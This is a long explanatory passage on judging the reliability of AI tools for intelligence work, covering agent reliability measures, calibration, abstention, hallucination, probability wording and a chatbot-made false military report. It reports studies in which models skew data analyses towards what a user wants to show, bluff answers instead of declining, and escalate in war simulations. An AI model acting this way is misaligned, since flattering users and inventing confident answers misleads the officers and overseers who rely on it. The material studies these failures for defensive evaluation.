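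If the desk runs every report three times and sends any disagreement to an analyst, the wavering tool's undetected errors fall from 1 in 100 reports to 1 in 400, and the analyst reads only 1.5% of the reports. Running the steady tool three times changes nothing, because it gives the same answer each time. The steady tool is better only if somebody learns to recognise the 1% of reports it gets wrong, as the clerk did with single-source reports. Setting the wavering tool's temperature to zero would make it repeat one answer, right or wrong, for most of the reports it now answers at random, so disagreement would no longer alert the desk to them.

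### Fifteen models and twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest were Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, released in March and April 2024. The newest were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, and a small Google model from May 2026. Each model worked as an agent, meaning it could take a series of steps by itself and use tools such as a web browser or a database.

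The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning, each with a short correct answer. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, dealing with a simulated customer, and succeeds if the booking database ends up as it should. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the rest.

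The researchers ran every task five times, at temperature zero where possible. They then had another model, GPT-4o, write five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. In one further round they renamed data fields and changed date formats, and in another they injected faults such as time-outs into a fifth of the agent's tool calls. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was and used GPT-4o to search the record for broken rules.

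The twelve resulting measures all run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents, averaged over both benchmarks. The scores come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

| Group | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same success or failure on each run | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
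| | Same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Same cost and time | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept when the wording changes | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Stated confidence matches success rate (calibration) | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Confidence separates successes from failures (discrimination) | 0.54–0.75 |
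| | Both together (Brier score) | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39–0.88 |

Overall reliability is the average of the first three groups, with the Brier score used as the measure of predictability. The researchers keep safety out of the average because a rare disaster would barely affect it. They also left out deliberate attacks, such as instructions planted in documents.

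The researchers acknowledge that what they call "reliability" is closer to dependability. They argue that the classical definition of reliability does not yet fit AI agents because nobody has settled what counts as a failure or which demands an agent will face. That objection is fair for an agent that may have to do anything, but weaker for a watch desk that handles one type of report and can count the varieties it receives.

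### Scoring consistency

Outcome consistency is calculated from p, the share of runs on a task that succeed. The variance of pass-or-fail results is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². The group averages this value over all tasks.

| Success rate p | Consistency (2p − 1)² | Chance that two runs end the same way |
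|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 82% |
| 1.0 | 1 | 100% |

The score drops quickly. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten on a task gets only 0.64. An agent that succeeds one time in ten also gets 0.64, because the formula treats success and failure alike. According to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* results page, the model completed only 20.5% of the airline tasks but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency because it failed so regularly.

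An earlier preprint of the study calculated this measure incorrectly. It used the variance formula for estimating a population from a sample, which gives a slightly larger figure. As a result, any task with mixed results scored below zero, and the software then set the score to zero. A task the agent completed four times out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36, so the preprint's consistency figures are not comparable with the corrected ones. Before the final version, the group also closed several gaps that let agents find GAIA's answers, for instance on websites that host copies of the benchmark.

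The corrected measure still has two weaknesses for judgement work. First, it records only whether each run succeeds or fails and ignores the answers themselves, so a tool that blames one country for an attack on Monday and another on Tuesday counts as consistent if both are innocent. Second, using only five runs makes a tool look more consistent than it is. A tool that answers by tossing a coin should score 0, but over five tosses it scores 0.2 on average, because five results can't split evenly and occasionally all agree.

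### What the runs showed

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

How small the difference in reliability looks depends partly on the scale. The least reliable of the 15 agents scores 0.69 overall and is 17% accurate, while the most reliable scores 0.87 and is 75% accurate. Between the two, the shortfall from a perfect reliability score falls by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13, and the error rate falls by 70%, from 83% to 25%. Reliability lags behind accuracy on this comparison, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

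Outcome consistency remains a problem even for the best agents. With five runs per task, the top score of 0.87 means that two runs of the same task ended differently about 8% of the time. At the lowest score, 0.55, they differed about 28% of the time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Some of the variation came from sources other than the arithmetic described above. The reasoning models ran at their providers' default settings, GAIA's agents searched a live web, and the simulated airline customer was also a language model. A user would face most of these sources of variation too.

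The agents coped well with faults and format changes but less well with rewording. However, the fault test was mild. According to the published procedure, most injected faults cleared on a retry before they reached the agent, and only about 2% of calls failed permanently. The paraphrases weren't perfect either. One question asked for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a paraphrase named France and Paris, so the agent no longer had to identify them.

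The robustness score is accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. A tool that gets 80% of cases right in both wordings scores 1, even if it gets different cases wrong each time. Rewording could then change whether the tool is right on up to 40% of cases. A desk that cares about individual reports should count how many judgements change when the wording changes.

The clearest progress was in calibration and in following rules. Recent models' stated confidence matches their success rate much better than earlier models' did, but they have improved far less at identifying which tasks they will fail. They also broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, where wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

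None of this covers the newest systems. As of late November, Princeton's tracker had no models newer than May 2026, and *HAL*, the same group's general leaderboard, has paused adding new ones. The closest thing to a newer result is the five-attempt score that OpenAI claims for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### When the user wants a particular answer

When an official asks an analyst to "show that the threat is overblown", the evidence hasn't changed, so a good analyst will reach the same conclusion as before. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They define intelligence as a model's ability to find the right answer, and integrity as its ability to stick to that answer under irrelevant pressure.

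The study used invented price records covering five years at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger, so that the merger's true effect was known. Prices rose gradually in three of the six departments, where the merger had raised them by 7% to 10% by the end of the period. It had no effect in the other three, so the average rise was about 4.2%. A competent analysis that averaged over all the departments and the whole period after the merger would find a rise of about 2%. Finding the full effect required noticing that the rise was gradual and that it differed between departments.

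Fourteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, analysed the data under three different requests. The neutral request asked whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The other two used the words "I want to show that", one for the claim that hospitals raise prices and the other for the claim that they do not. Google's models answered each request 15 times and the others 30 times. A second round disguised the same data as shop revenues, bringing the total to 2,160 answers.

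The researchers measured the shift as a fraction of the model's neutral estimate:

shift = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

If a model finds a 2% rise under the neutral request and 0.5% when the user wants no rise, the shift is 0.75. A shift of 0 means the estimate did not change, and 1 means it fell to zero. Allen and Peterson chart each model's shift but don't tabulate the values. They report that the four models named above were among the most accurate under neutral wording, but that their estimates fell sharply when the user wanted no effect. The best models' estimates generally went up when the user asked for a rise. The shop version produced the same overall pattern.

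The models also changed their methods depending on the request. They were generally most likely to include a standard statistical control when the request was neutral. Few identified the price rise as gradual. Those that did were mostly leading models whose user wanted to show a rise, in which case accounting for the delay would make the effect look bigger. This bias is hard to spot because each choice is defensible and a reviewer sees only the choices the model made.

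Allen and Peterson suggest that a capable model can find more ways to analyse the data and is better at inferring what result the user hopes for, which makes it both more able and more likely to produce that result. They also raise the opposite possibility, that a capable model should be better at ignoring irrelevant information. Their data fit the first account better, but some of the trade-off may come from the measure. A weak model that finds no effect under the neutral request has no finding to abandon when the user wants no effect, so its failure to find one can look like resistance to pressure. The request to "use the attached dataset to show this effect" is also close to an instruction to argue one side. A lawyer's assistant given that request could honestly look for the most favourable analysis, provided the lawyer knew what they were getting.

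That defence fails for a judgement tool, because the officer who reads the result may not know how someone phrased the question. People are not immune either. Allen and Peterson cite a 2018 experiment by Silberzahn and colleagues in which 29 research teams analysed one dataset, with no reward for any particular answer, and reached effects ranging from slightly negative to nearly a threefold increase in the odds. But while a desk can't ask an analyst to judge a report again as though the ambassador had never called it nonsense, it can run the report through a tool three times: once neutrally, once with a request to show that the threat is real, and once with a request to show that it is not. If the conclusion changes, the desk knows that the evidence did not settle it.

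### Steady but skewed

A tool can pass all of these tests and still have a consistent bias towards one answer. Suppose two tools assess the same report and both put the chance of an attack at 10%. One marks a report "act" when the chance is above 5%, and the other only when it is above 20%. The two tools will give opposite marks because they apply different risk thresholds, even though each gives the same mark on every run and however the question is worded.

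Eric Jing Du and colleagues at the University of Florida looked for attitudes to risk in *Benchmarking Risk Attitudes of Large Language Models*, as described in *Understanding How AI Performs in High-Risk Situations* (gHale, 2026). They gave models the same medical triage case hundreds of times, wiping the conversation each time, and the models' assessments of the risk stayed very consistent. They also had models steer a drone through a windy, crowded city and choose a portfolio of stocks and bonds. Models varied widely in how much risk they took, and a model that took risks in one task tended to take them in the others.

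Du concludes that the models are more than probability machines and have some internal mechanism behind this steadiness. Repetition alone doesn't show that, since a loaded die also gives steady results over hundreds of throws. The agreement between tasks is better evidence of a general attitude, but the article gives no figures for how strong that agreement is.

Human experts read the models' decision logs without knowing which model had written each one, and ranked the models by risk. Their rankings differed markedly from how much risk the models actually took. An agency might therefore choose a model because its prose is cautious, then find that its decisions are not. Training on human feedback also changed the models' attitudes to risk significantly, so a new version of a model may take more risk than the old one.

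Crisis simulations raise the same worry with higher stakes. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight imaginary countries. All five models showed some escalation, often unpredictably. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are now old, and because no humans played the same game for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules.

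In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models for free-text advice in a simulated military crisis. The advice differed in substance from run to run. For most of the models, rewording the prompt at temperature zero could change the advice more than random sampling did.

A desk can reduce the effect of a tool's attitude to risk by asking the tool for a probability and applying the desk's own cut-off. This works only if the attitude has not already affected the probability. The desk can check by scoring the tool on old reports with known outcomes and seeing whether its probabilities are mostly too high or mostly too low.

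### Whether more capability would make this unnecessary

All these measures remain useful while models still make mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would also be perfectly consistent, but they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones. Working on accuracy alone is not enough in the meantime, because two models with the same accuracy can still differ, as tools A and B did, in whether anybody can tell beforehand where they will fail.

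Their leaderboard supports the sceptic's case more than their conclusions do. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, and the four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. This is partly a result of how the metrics are defined. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, so an agent that always claims to be certain gets a score equal to its accuracy. Accuracy also sets a minimum for outcome consistency. An agent that is right 80% of the time can score anything from 0.36 to 1, but one that is right 99% of the time can't score below 0.96.

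The link is much weaker for individual measures. The correlation between accuracy and outcome consistency is about 0.43, and the least accurate agent, at 17%, scores 0.80 for consistency. The agent least affected by rewording is right only half the time. If Allen and Peterson are right, some kinds of consistency have got worse as models have become more accurate.

The sceptic is probably right that average consistency will become less informative as accuracy rises, but that does not help a desk whose worst cases are rare. Suppose the earlier tool, which failed only on deliberate deceptions, now has an even chance of judging each one correctly on every run. In quiet months, when 1% of reports are deceptions, it is right 99.5% of the time and scores 0.99 for outcome consistency, so nobody would think it needed further testing. When an opponent raises the share of deceptions to 20%, its accuracy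 falls to 90% and its consistency to 0.80. The desk could have found this weakness beforehand by running a few dozen known deceptions several times each and scoring them separately.

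## Stating confidence and declining to judge

Testing a tool on known deceptions shows how often it fails on them, but an officer with a single report needs to know whether to trust the tool's answer on that report. A confidence figure can help. If the figure is low, the desk can use deferral, where the tool declines to judge the case and passes it to a person or another method. Tool B, the 88% tool, needed a clerk to recognise the cases it was likely to get wrong. A tool with informative confidence figures could do part of that work itself.

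### Four ways to get a number

The easiest way for the desk to get a confidence figure is to show the model the report and its answer, then ask how likely the answer is to be right. The model might reply 85%, but it writes that number in the same way as the rest of its text, so the number need not match how often such answers have been right in the past. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that models tended to be overconfident, and that most of their figures were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. Models can also be poor at checking their own work. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an older experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its own plans for rearranging blocks and accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones.

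Some software can read the probabilities that the model computed before it picked each token. If the tool has to reply "act" or "file", and the model gave "act" 70%, the desk can take 70% as the confidence. This works less well for longer answers, because the model splits the probability of a single judgement between different wordings, such as "an attack is likely" and "they will probably attack". If the model writes out its working first, the working usually determines the answer, so the final word gets nearly 100% whether or not the working was sound.

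A variant called P(True) avoids the wording problem. It shows the model its finished answer in a new conversation, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability of the option meaning "yes". Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used it on small open models and averaged over both orders of the options, which matters because models can favour whichever comes first. Moon also found that later training can distort token probabilities. Across four model families, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by about 9 percentage points at the stage that trains a model to prefer some answers to others.

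The desk can estimate confidence from the answers alone by checking how often repeated runs agree. It gives the tool the same report ten times, and if eight of the answers are "act", it takes 80% as the confidence. This takes ten times as much computation, and with free text another program has to group the answers by meaning. The method also fails on a tool that gives the same answer every time, like the one in the previous section, because its repeated mistakes would get a confidence of 100%.

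An agency with enough old cases can train a separate predictor to estimate the probability that a new answer is right. The predictor learns from past reports, the tool's answers and whether they proved right, sometimes with signals from inside the tool's model. Because it learns from the tool's mistakes, it can correct consistent overconfidence. But the embassy desk has few real attacks to train it on, and the corrections may not carry over to new material. Moon adjusted P(True) scores on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another. At a threshold of 75%, this did worse than simply instructing the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain".

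### Calibration is not enough

To measure calibration error, evaluators sort answers into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |share right − average confidence|

If the answers in one bin average 85% confidence and 70% of them are right, that bin has a gap of 15 points.

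Discrimination measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Evaluators usually report it as the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of right answers above each possible confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. The area underneath equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and confidence unrelated to correctness scores 0.5.

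The Brier score reflects both properties. It is usually the average squared gap, so zero is perfect, but the Princeton group subtracts that average from 1.

Two hypothetical tools each get 900 of 1,000 cases right. Tool C attaches 90% confidence to every answer. Tool D attaches 97.5% confidence to 800 answers, of which 780 are right, and 60% confidence to the other 200, of which 120 are right.

| | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
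|---|---|---|---|
| Tool C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| Tool D | 0 | 0.83 | 0.068 |

Both tools are perfectly calibrated, but C's figures cannot tell anyone which answers to check.

Poor calibration is often easy to repair. If answers marked "95%" have been right 80% of the time, the desk can relabel them "80%". Relabelling doesn't change how the answers rank, so it can't fix poor discrimination. The Princeton test results are therefore a concern, because recent models improved much more on calibration than on discrimination.

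A good calibration score doesn't show that a tool is often right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model could be wrong every time, state 0% confidence every time, and have no calibration error. An officer who ignored the stated confidence and relied on the answers would be better off if the model had not answered.

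### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Suppose the desk sends the 200 least confident answers to people. With Tool D, 80 of the 100 errors are among them, which leaves 20 errors in the 800 answers the tool still gives, a rate of 2.5%. Tool C has no least confident answers, so the desk can only choose 200 at random. That removes about 20 errors and leaves about 80 in the other 800, so the error rate stays at about 10%.

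If people get 4% of the deferred cases wrong, the total is 28 errors with D and 88 with C. As with tool B, these totals depend on whether people find the deferred cases no harder than usual and have time for all of them.

In evaluations, a tool's coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers. Plotting risk against coverage shows how the error rate changes as the tool declines to judge more cases.

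| Share of cases answered | Tool C's error rate | Tool D's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 6.7% |
| 80% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 2.5% |

Deferring more than 200 cases doesn't lower D's error rate, because its remaining 20 errors have the same 97.5% confidence as its correct answers. If the desk can tolerate only one error in 200, no confidence cut-off will achieve that rate.

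An opponent will try to cause more of these confident errors. A planted report written to convince an analyst will probably make the tool more confident too. A desk should therefore draw separate curves for known deceptions and reports of real attacks.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns confidence scores into a guarantee, even if the scores are badly calibrated. The desk first collects, say, 999 old reports with known answers. For each, it calculates 1 minus the probability the tool gave to the correct mark, so a high result means a bad miss. It then sorts the results from lowest to highest. For a 95% guarantee, it takes the one at position 0.95 × (999 + 1), which is the 950th. Suppose that value is 0.7.

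For each new report, the desk keeps every mark that the tool gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.7, or 30%. If the tool gives "act" 80% and "file" 20%, the desk keeps only "act" and uses it. If the split is 60% to 40%, the desk keeps both and sends the report to a person. The marks it keeps will include the correct one at least 95% of the time, on average.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that if somebody shuffled the new report in with the old ones, nobody could tell which was new. An opponent who changes tactics breaks this assumption, and a new translator or a different war might too. The desk may not notice for months that the assumption has failed, because the software still prints "95%". Samani and Atkeson similarly warn that any estimate of a model's reliability holds only for inputs like those tested.

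Even when the assumption holds, people can easily read too much into the guarantee. It allows mistakes on 5% of all reports, but a report that keeps both marks can't count as a mistake. If a fifth of reports keep both, all the mistakes fall among the four-fifths that the tool decides, where the error rate may reach 6.25%. The guarantee also covers all reports together, not each kind separately. Only four of the desk's 12,000 reports a year concern real attacks, so the tool could rule out the correct mark on all four and still meet the 95% guarantee.

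The desk could run the procedure on real attacks alone, but to guarantee a miss rate of 1 in 400, it would need at least 399 past reports of them. At four reports a year, collecting that many would take about a century.

### Why models guess

These methods would matter less if models declined whenever they lacked an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why they often invent one instead. All but one of its authors worked at OpenAI, so the criticism comes from within the industry.

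A model trained on text can learn regular patterns such as spelling, but it can't work out arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that after this training, a model's rate of invented answers about such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appeared exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appeared once, the model should invent at least about 20% of its answers about birthdays. Facts seen once matter because if many facts appear only once in a large sample, many others probably didn't appear at all.

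Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". Of ten influential benchmarks that the group examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by these scores, so they tend to keep the version that guesses.

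The group's 2026 paper gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, so o4-mini is the better model on accuracy alone. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got only 20.8% wrong because it declined to answer the other 63.2%.

Kalai and colleagues want test-setters to tell the model the scoring rule. If the model should answer only when it is more than t likely to be right, then a right answer should earn 1 point, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points, and declining should score 0. At t = 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is exactly 90% sure then gains 0.9 points on average from being right and loses 0.9 (0.1 × 9) from being wrong, so its expected score is 0 whether it answers or declines.

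In one test, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every question twice and declined if they judged that their two answers disagreed. For Gemini, this check cut wrong answers from 28% to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so the safer version would have scored lower on an ordinary leaderboard. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

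### Whether better scoring would fix it

Benchmarks encourage bluffing, and human ratings may too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their ratings teaches models the same habit. If that is right, changing the leaderboards would remove only part of the problem.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) responds to claims of this kind by arguing that a model can always decline to answer. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the proof counts any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination and so doesn't rule out a model that declines instead of inventing an answer. OpenAI also argues that a model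 need not be large to recognise its limits. A model with no ability in Māori can decline questions in it, while one with a little has to estimate how reliable its answers are.

Moon's results are harder to rebut because Moon tested the proposal directly, on 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding one line that told the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. An evaluator who saw only the first result would conclude that the models had become careful, when they had mostly responded to the wording. Without the line, some models declined questions at one threshold and then answered them at a stricter one.

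Larger models may do better. The four in Kalai and colleagues' test declined more often as the penalty rose, though not nearly enough. But Kumaran and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to answer multiple-choice questions whenever it was more than 10% confident, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. By Moon's account, it declined 47% of them, even though each question had four options and a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right.

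That gives the desk another reason to ask the tool only for a probability and apply its own cut-off. This guarantees that a stricter cut-off won't lead to more answers, whereas stating the threshold in the prompt does not. Moon also trained a model to follow stated thresholds, but the model did not follow new ones consistently. A later version trained on more thresholds still failed a test that Moon had set in advance.

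### How often current models decline

A prominent leaderboard now penalises guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 factual questions. Artificial Analysis (2025) gives one point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining, then reports the result on a scale from −100 to 100. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports that the best model scored 4.8 and only two others scored above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44.

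Comparing the most accurate models on the test in April and September 2026 suggests where the gains came from. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of all it did not get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

Most of the improvement comes from models knowing more. When Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't get a question right, it still gives a wrong answer instead of declining about three times in four. A one-point penalty for wrong answers rewards any guess that is more than 50% likely to be right, and that threshold is far too low for a high-consequence judgement.

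The share in the last column, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, can also mislead. A very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%. A tool can get a rate that low by declining nearly every question it would have got wrong, or simply by declining nearly every question.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) separates these two habits. It gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science with an option to abstain, then replaced the correct answer with another wrong one. With the correct answer present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of questions, and GPT-6 Astra abstained on 63%. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, and by no more than 11 for any model. Terra therefore still chose an answer on at least 88% of the questions that had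 no correct option. Astra abstained far more often, but at a similar rate whether or not a correct answer was available.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading models on 6,069 images, each with an instruction for a robot. The models declined 41.3% of the time when the instruction referred to a missing object, but only 2.6% of the time when it could have meant more than one object. The GPT-5.4 family did worse with more reasoning, perhaps because a model that thinks for longer finds a way to carry out an instruction it should have questioned. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports a similar finding from AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable questions, where training models to reason made them worse at declining.

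*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists six reasons, all covered by AbstentionBench, why a question may have no good answer. The question may leave out a necessary fact, ask for something nobody knows, rest on a false premise, call for a subjective opinion, have several meanings, or have an answer that has changed since the model's training. Most of these problems arise in intelligence questions. An officer might ask when a militia moved its explosives to the port, although there is no report that it did. A tool could give a date with 95% confidence, but the figure would not help, because the question wrongly takes the move as established. The desk needs a separate check that the evidence supports the premise.

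### Likelihood in words

Intelligence reports usually express uncertainty in words, and readers disagree about what the words mean. Sherman Kent, who helped develop the CIA's methods of analysis, gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

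Agencies now publish scales. The American one comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, and the British one from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
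| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the US intelligence scale and a "realistic possibility" on the UK one. A model trained on documents from both countries, and on newspapers that follow neither scale, may use a word like "unlikely" in any of these senses unless someone tells it which scale to apply.

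The scales are also too coarse for rare threats. In the screening example, a records check was worthwhile at a chance of 1 in 5,001, and a week's detention only at 1 in 51. The first chance is below the bottom of the American scale, and the second is labelled "almost no chance".

Publishing a scale for probability terms doesn't ensure that readers follow it. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how volunteers in 24 countries interpreted the terms used by the UN's climate panel. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

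Models have a different weakness when they interpret other people's expressions of uncertainty. Belém and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked ten models what probability a speaker had in mind when using words such as "probably". Seven gave numbers much like people's. But whether the speaker's statement was true, which should have made no difference, affected the models' answers more than people's. A tool that summarises an informant's "probably" might therefore strengthen it when the model itself rates the claim as likely, and the officer would mistake the model's estimate for the informant's.

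*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people also overestimated how often models' answers were right, and that longer explanations raised their trust even though the answers were no more accurate. Changing the wording to match the model's internal confidence made people better at judging which answers were right. A desk can apply this by having the tool produce a numerical confidence level, using ordinary software to pick the matching term from the agency's scale, and printing both.

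A tool should also state how likely an event is separately from how confident it is in that assessment. A 10% chance of attack may rest on twenty good reports or on almost nothing, and in the second case a single new report could change it completely. Directive 203 treats likelihood and the analyst's confidence as separate, and forbids combining them in one sentence. A tool that writes "we are 90% confident that an attack is unlikely" breaks that rule and leaves the reader unsure whether the 90% describes the likelihood or the confidence.

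### What forecasting contests show

Forecasting contests provide the best public evidence on how well models judge uncertain questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing contest called ForecastBench, which uses a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty (lower is better). In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional prediction records, scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101. Answering "50%" to every question would score 0.25 on the ordinary Brier score. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

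Models may now have caught up, but contest questions usually come with plenty of published information. A model can also pick up other people's forecasts from the news and betting markets, whereas an analyst with a secret report from one informant has no such forecasts to copy. Nobody in these contests gains by planting false evidence for the models to read.

Contest scores, like overall accuracy, can also make a useless tool look good when events are rare. A tool that gave each of the embassy desk's reports a 0% chance of being about a real attack would have a Brier score of about 0.0003, far better than any superforecaster's.

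## Invented, planted and missing evidence

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. This false claim came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

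Report (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency whose summary seems to stay close to CNN's wording, describes what happened. A special operations analyst used a chatbot that combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the ship's cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format that officers trust, and sent it out. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the analyst's report more closely and found the error.

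A fairly ordinary check at any of the earlier steps might have caught the mistake. None of the published accounts mentions one.

| Step | What reportedly happened | Check that seems to have been absent |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | The chatbot misidentified the cargo | Somebody comparing its answer with the ship's manifest |
| Writing | AI put the finding into standard format | A note of which parts AI had produced |
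| Release | The analyst sent the report out | A colleague going back to the evidence first |
| Planning | Forces prepared to board the ship | Confirmation from a separate source before aircraft took off |

Only the last check before the boarding caught the false report, and nobody has said publicly what prompted that check. If a standing rule required someone to trace a report to its evidence before any boarding, the system worked, though very late. But the next false report may get through if this one was caught because an officer just happened to be curious.

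The story rests on unnamed sources. Four described the move to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and only one called the report "entirely false". CNN could not establish what the cargo was. The Tribune's *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US-China military confrontation* reports that it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that nobody has established whether it was GenAI.mil. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* notes that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. One of CNN's sources said that such errors had happened elsewhere in the intelligence agencies but gave no number, so we can't infer from this case how often they occur.

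Officials also told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking AI-produced information, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Three Democratic senators have since asked inspectors general to investigate. Their letter, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, calls for standards strong enough to keep AI-generated errors out of every intelligence report sent out. No process can guarantee that, but requiring someone to open the manifest would have helped.

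### A football match that never took place

A British case is much better documented, because a parliamentary committee and the police inspectorate both looked into it. In October 2025 a safety group convened by Birmingham City Council barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa the following month. The group relied on West Midlands Police to assess the risk, and the police's intelligence mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never happened.

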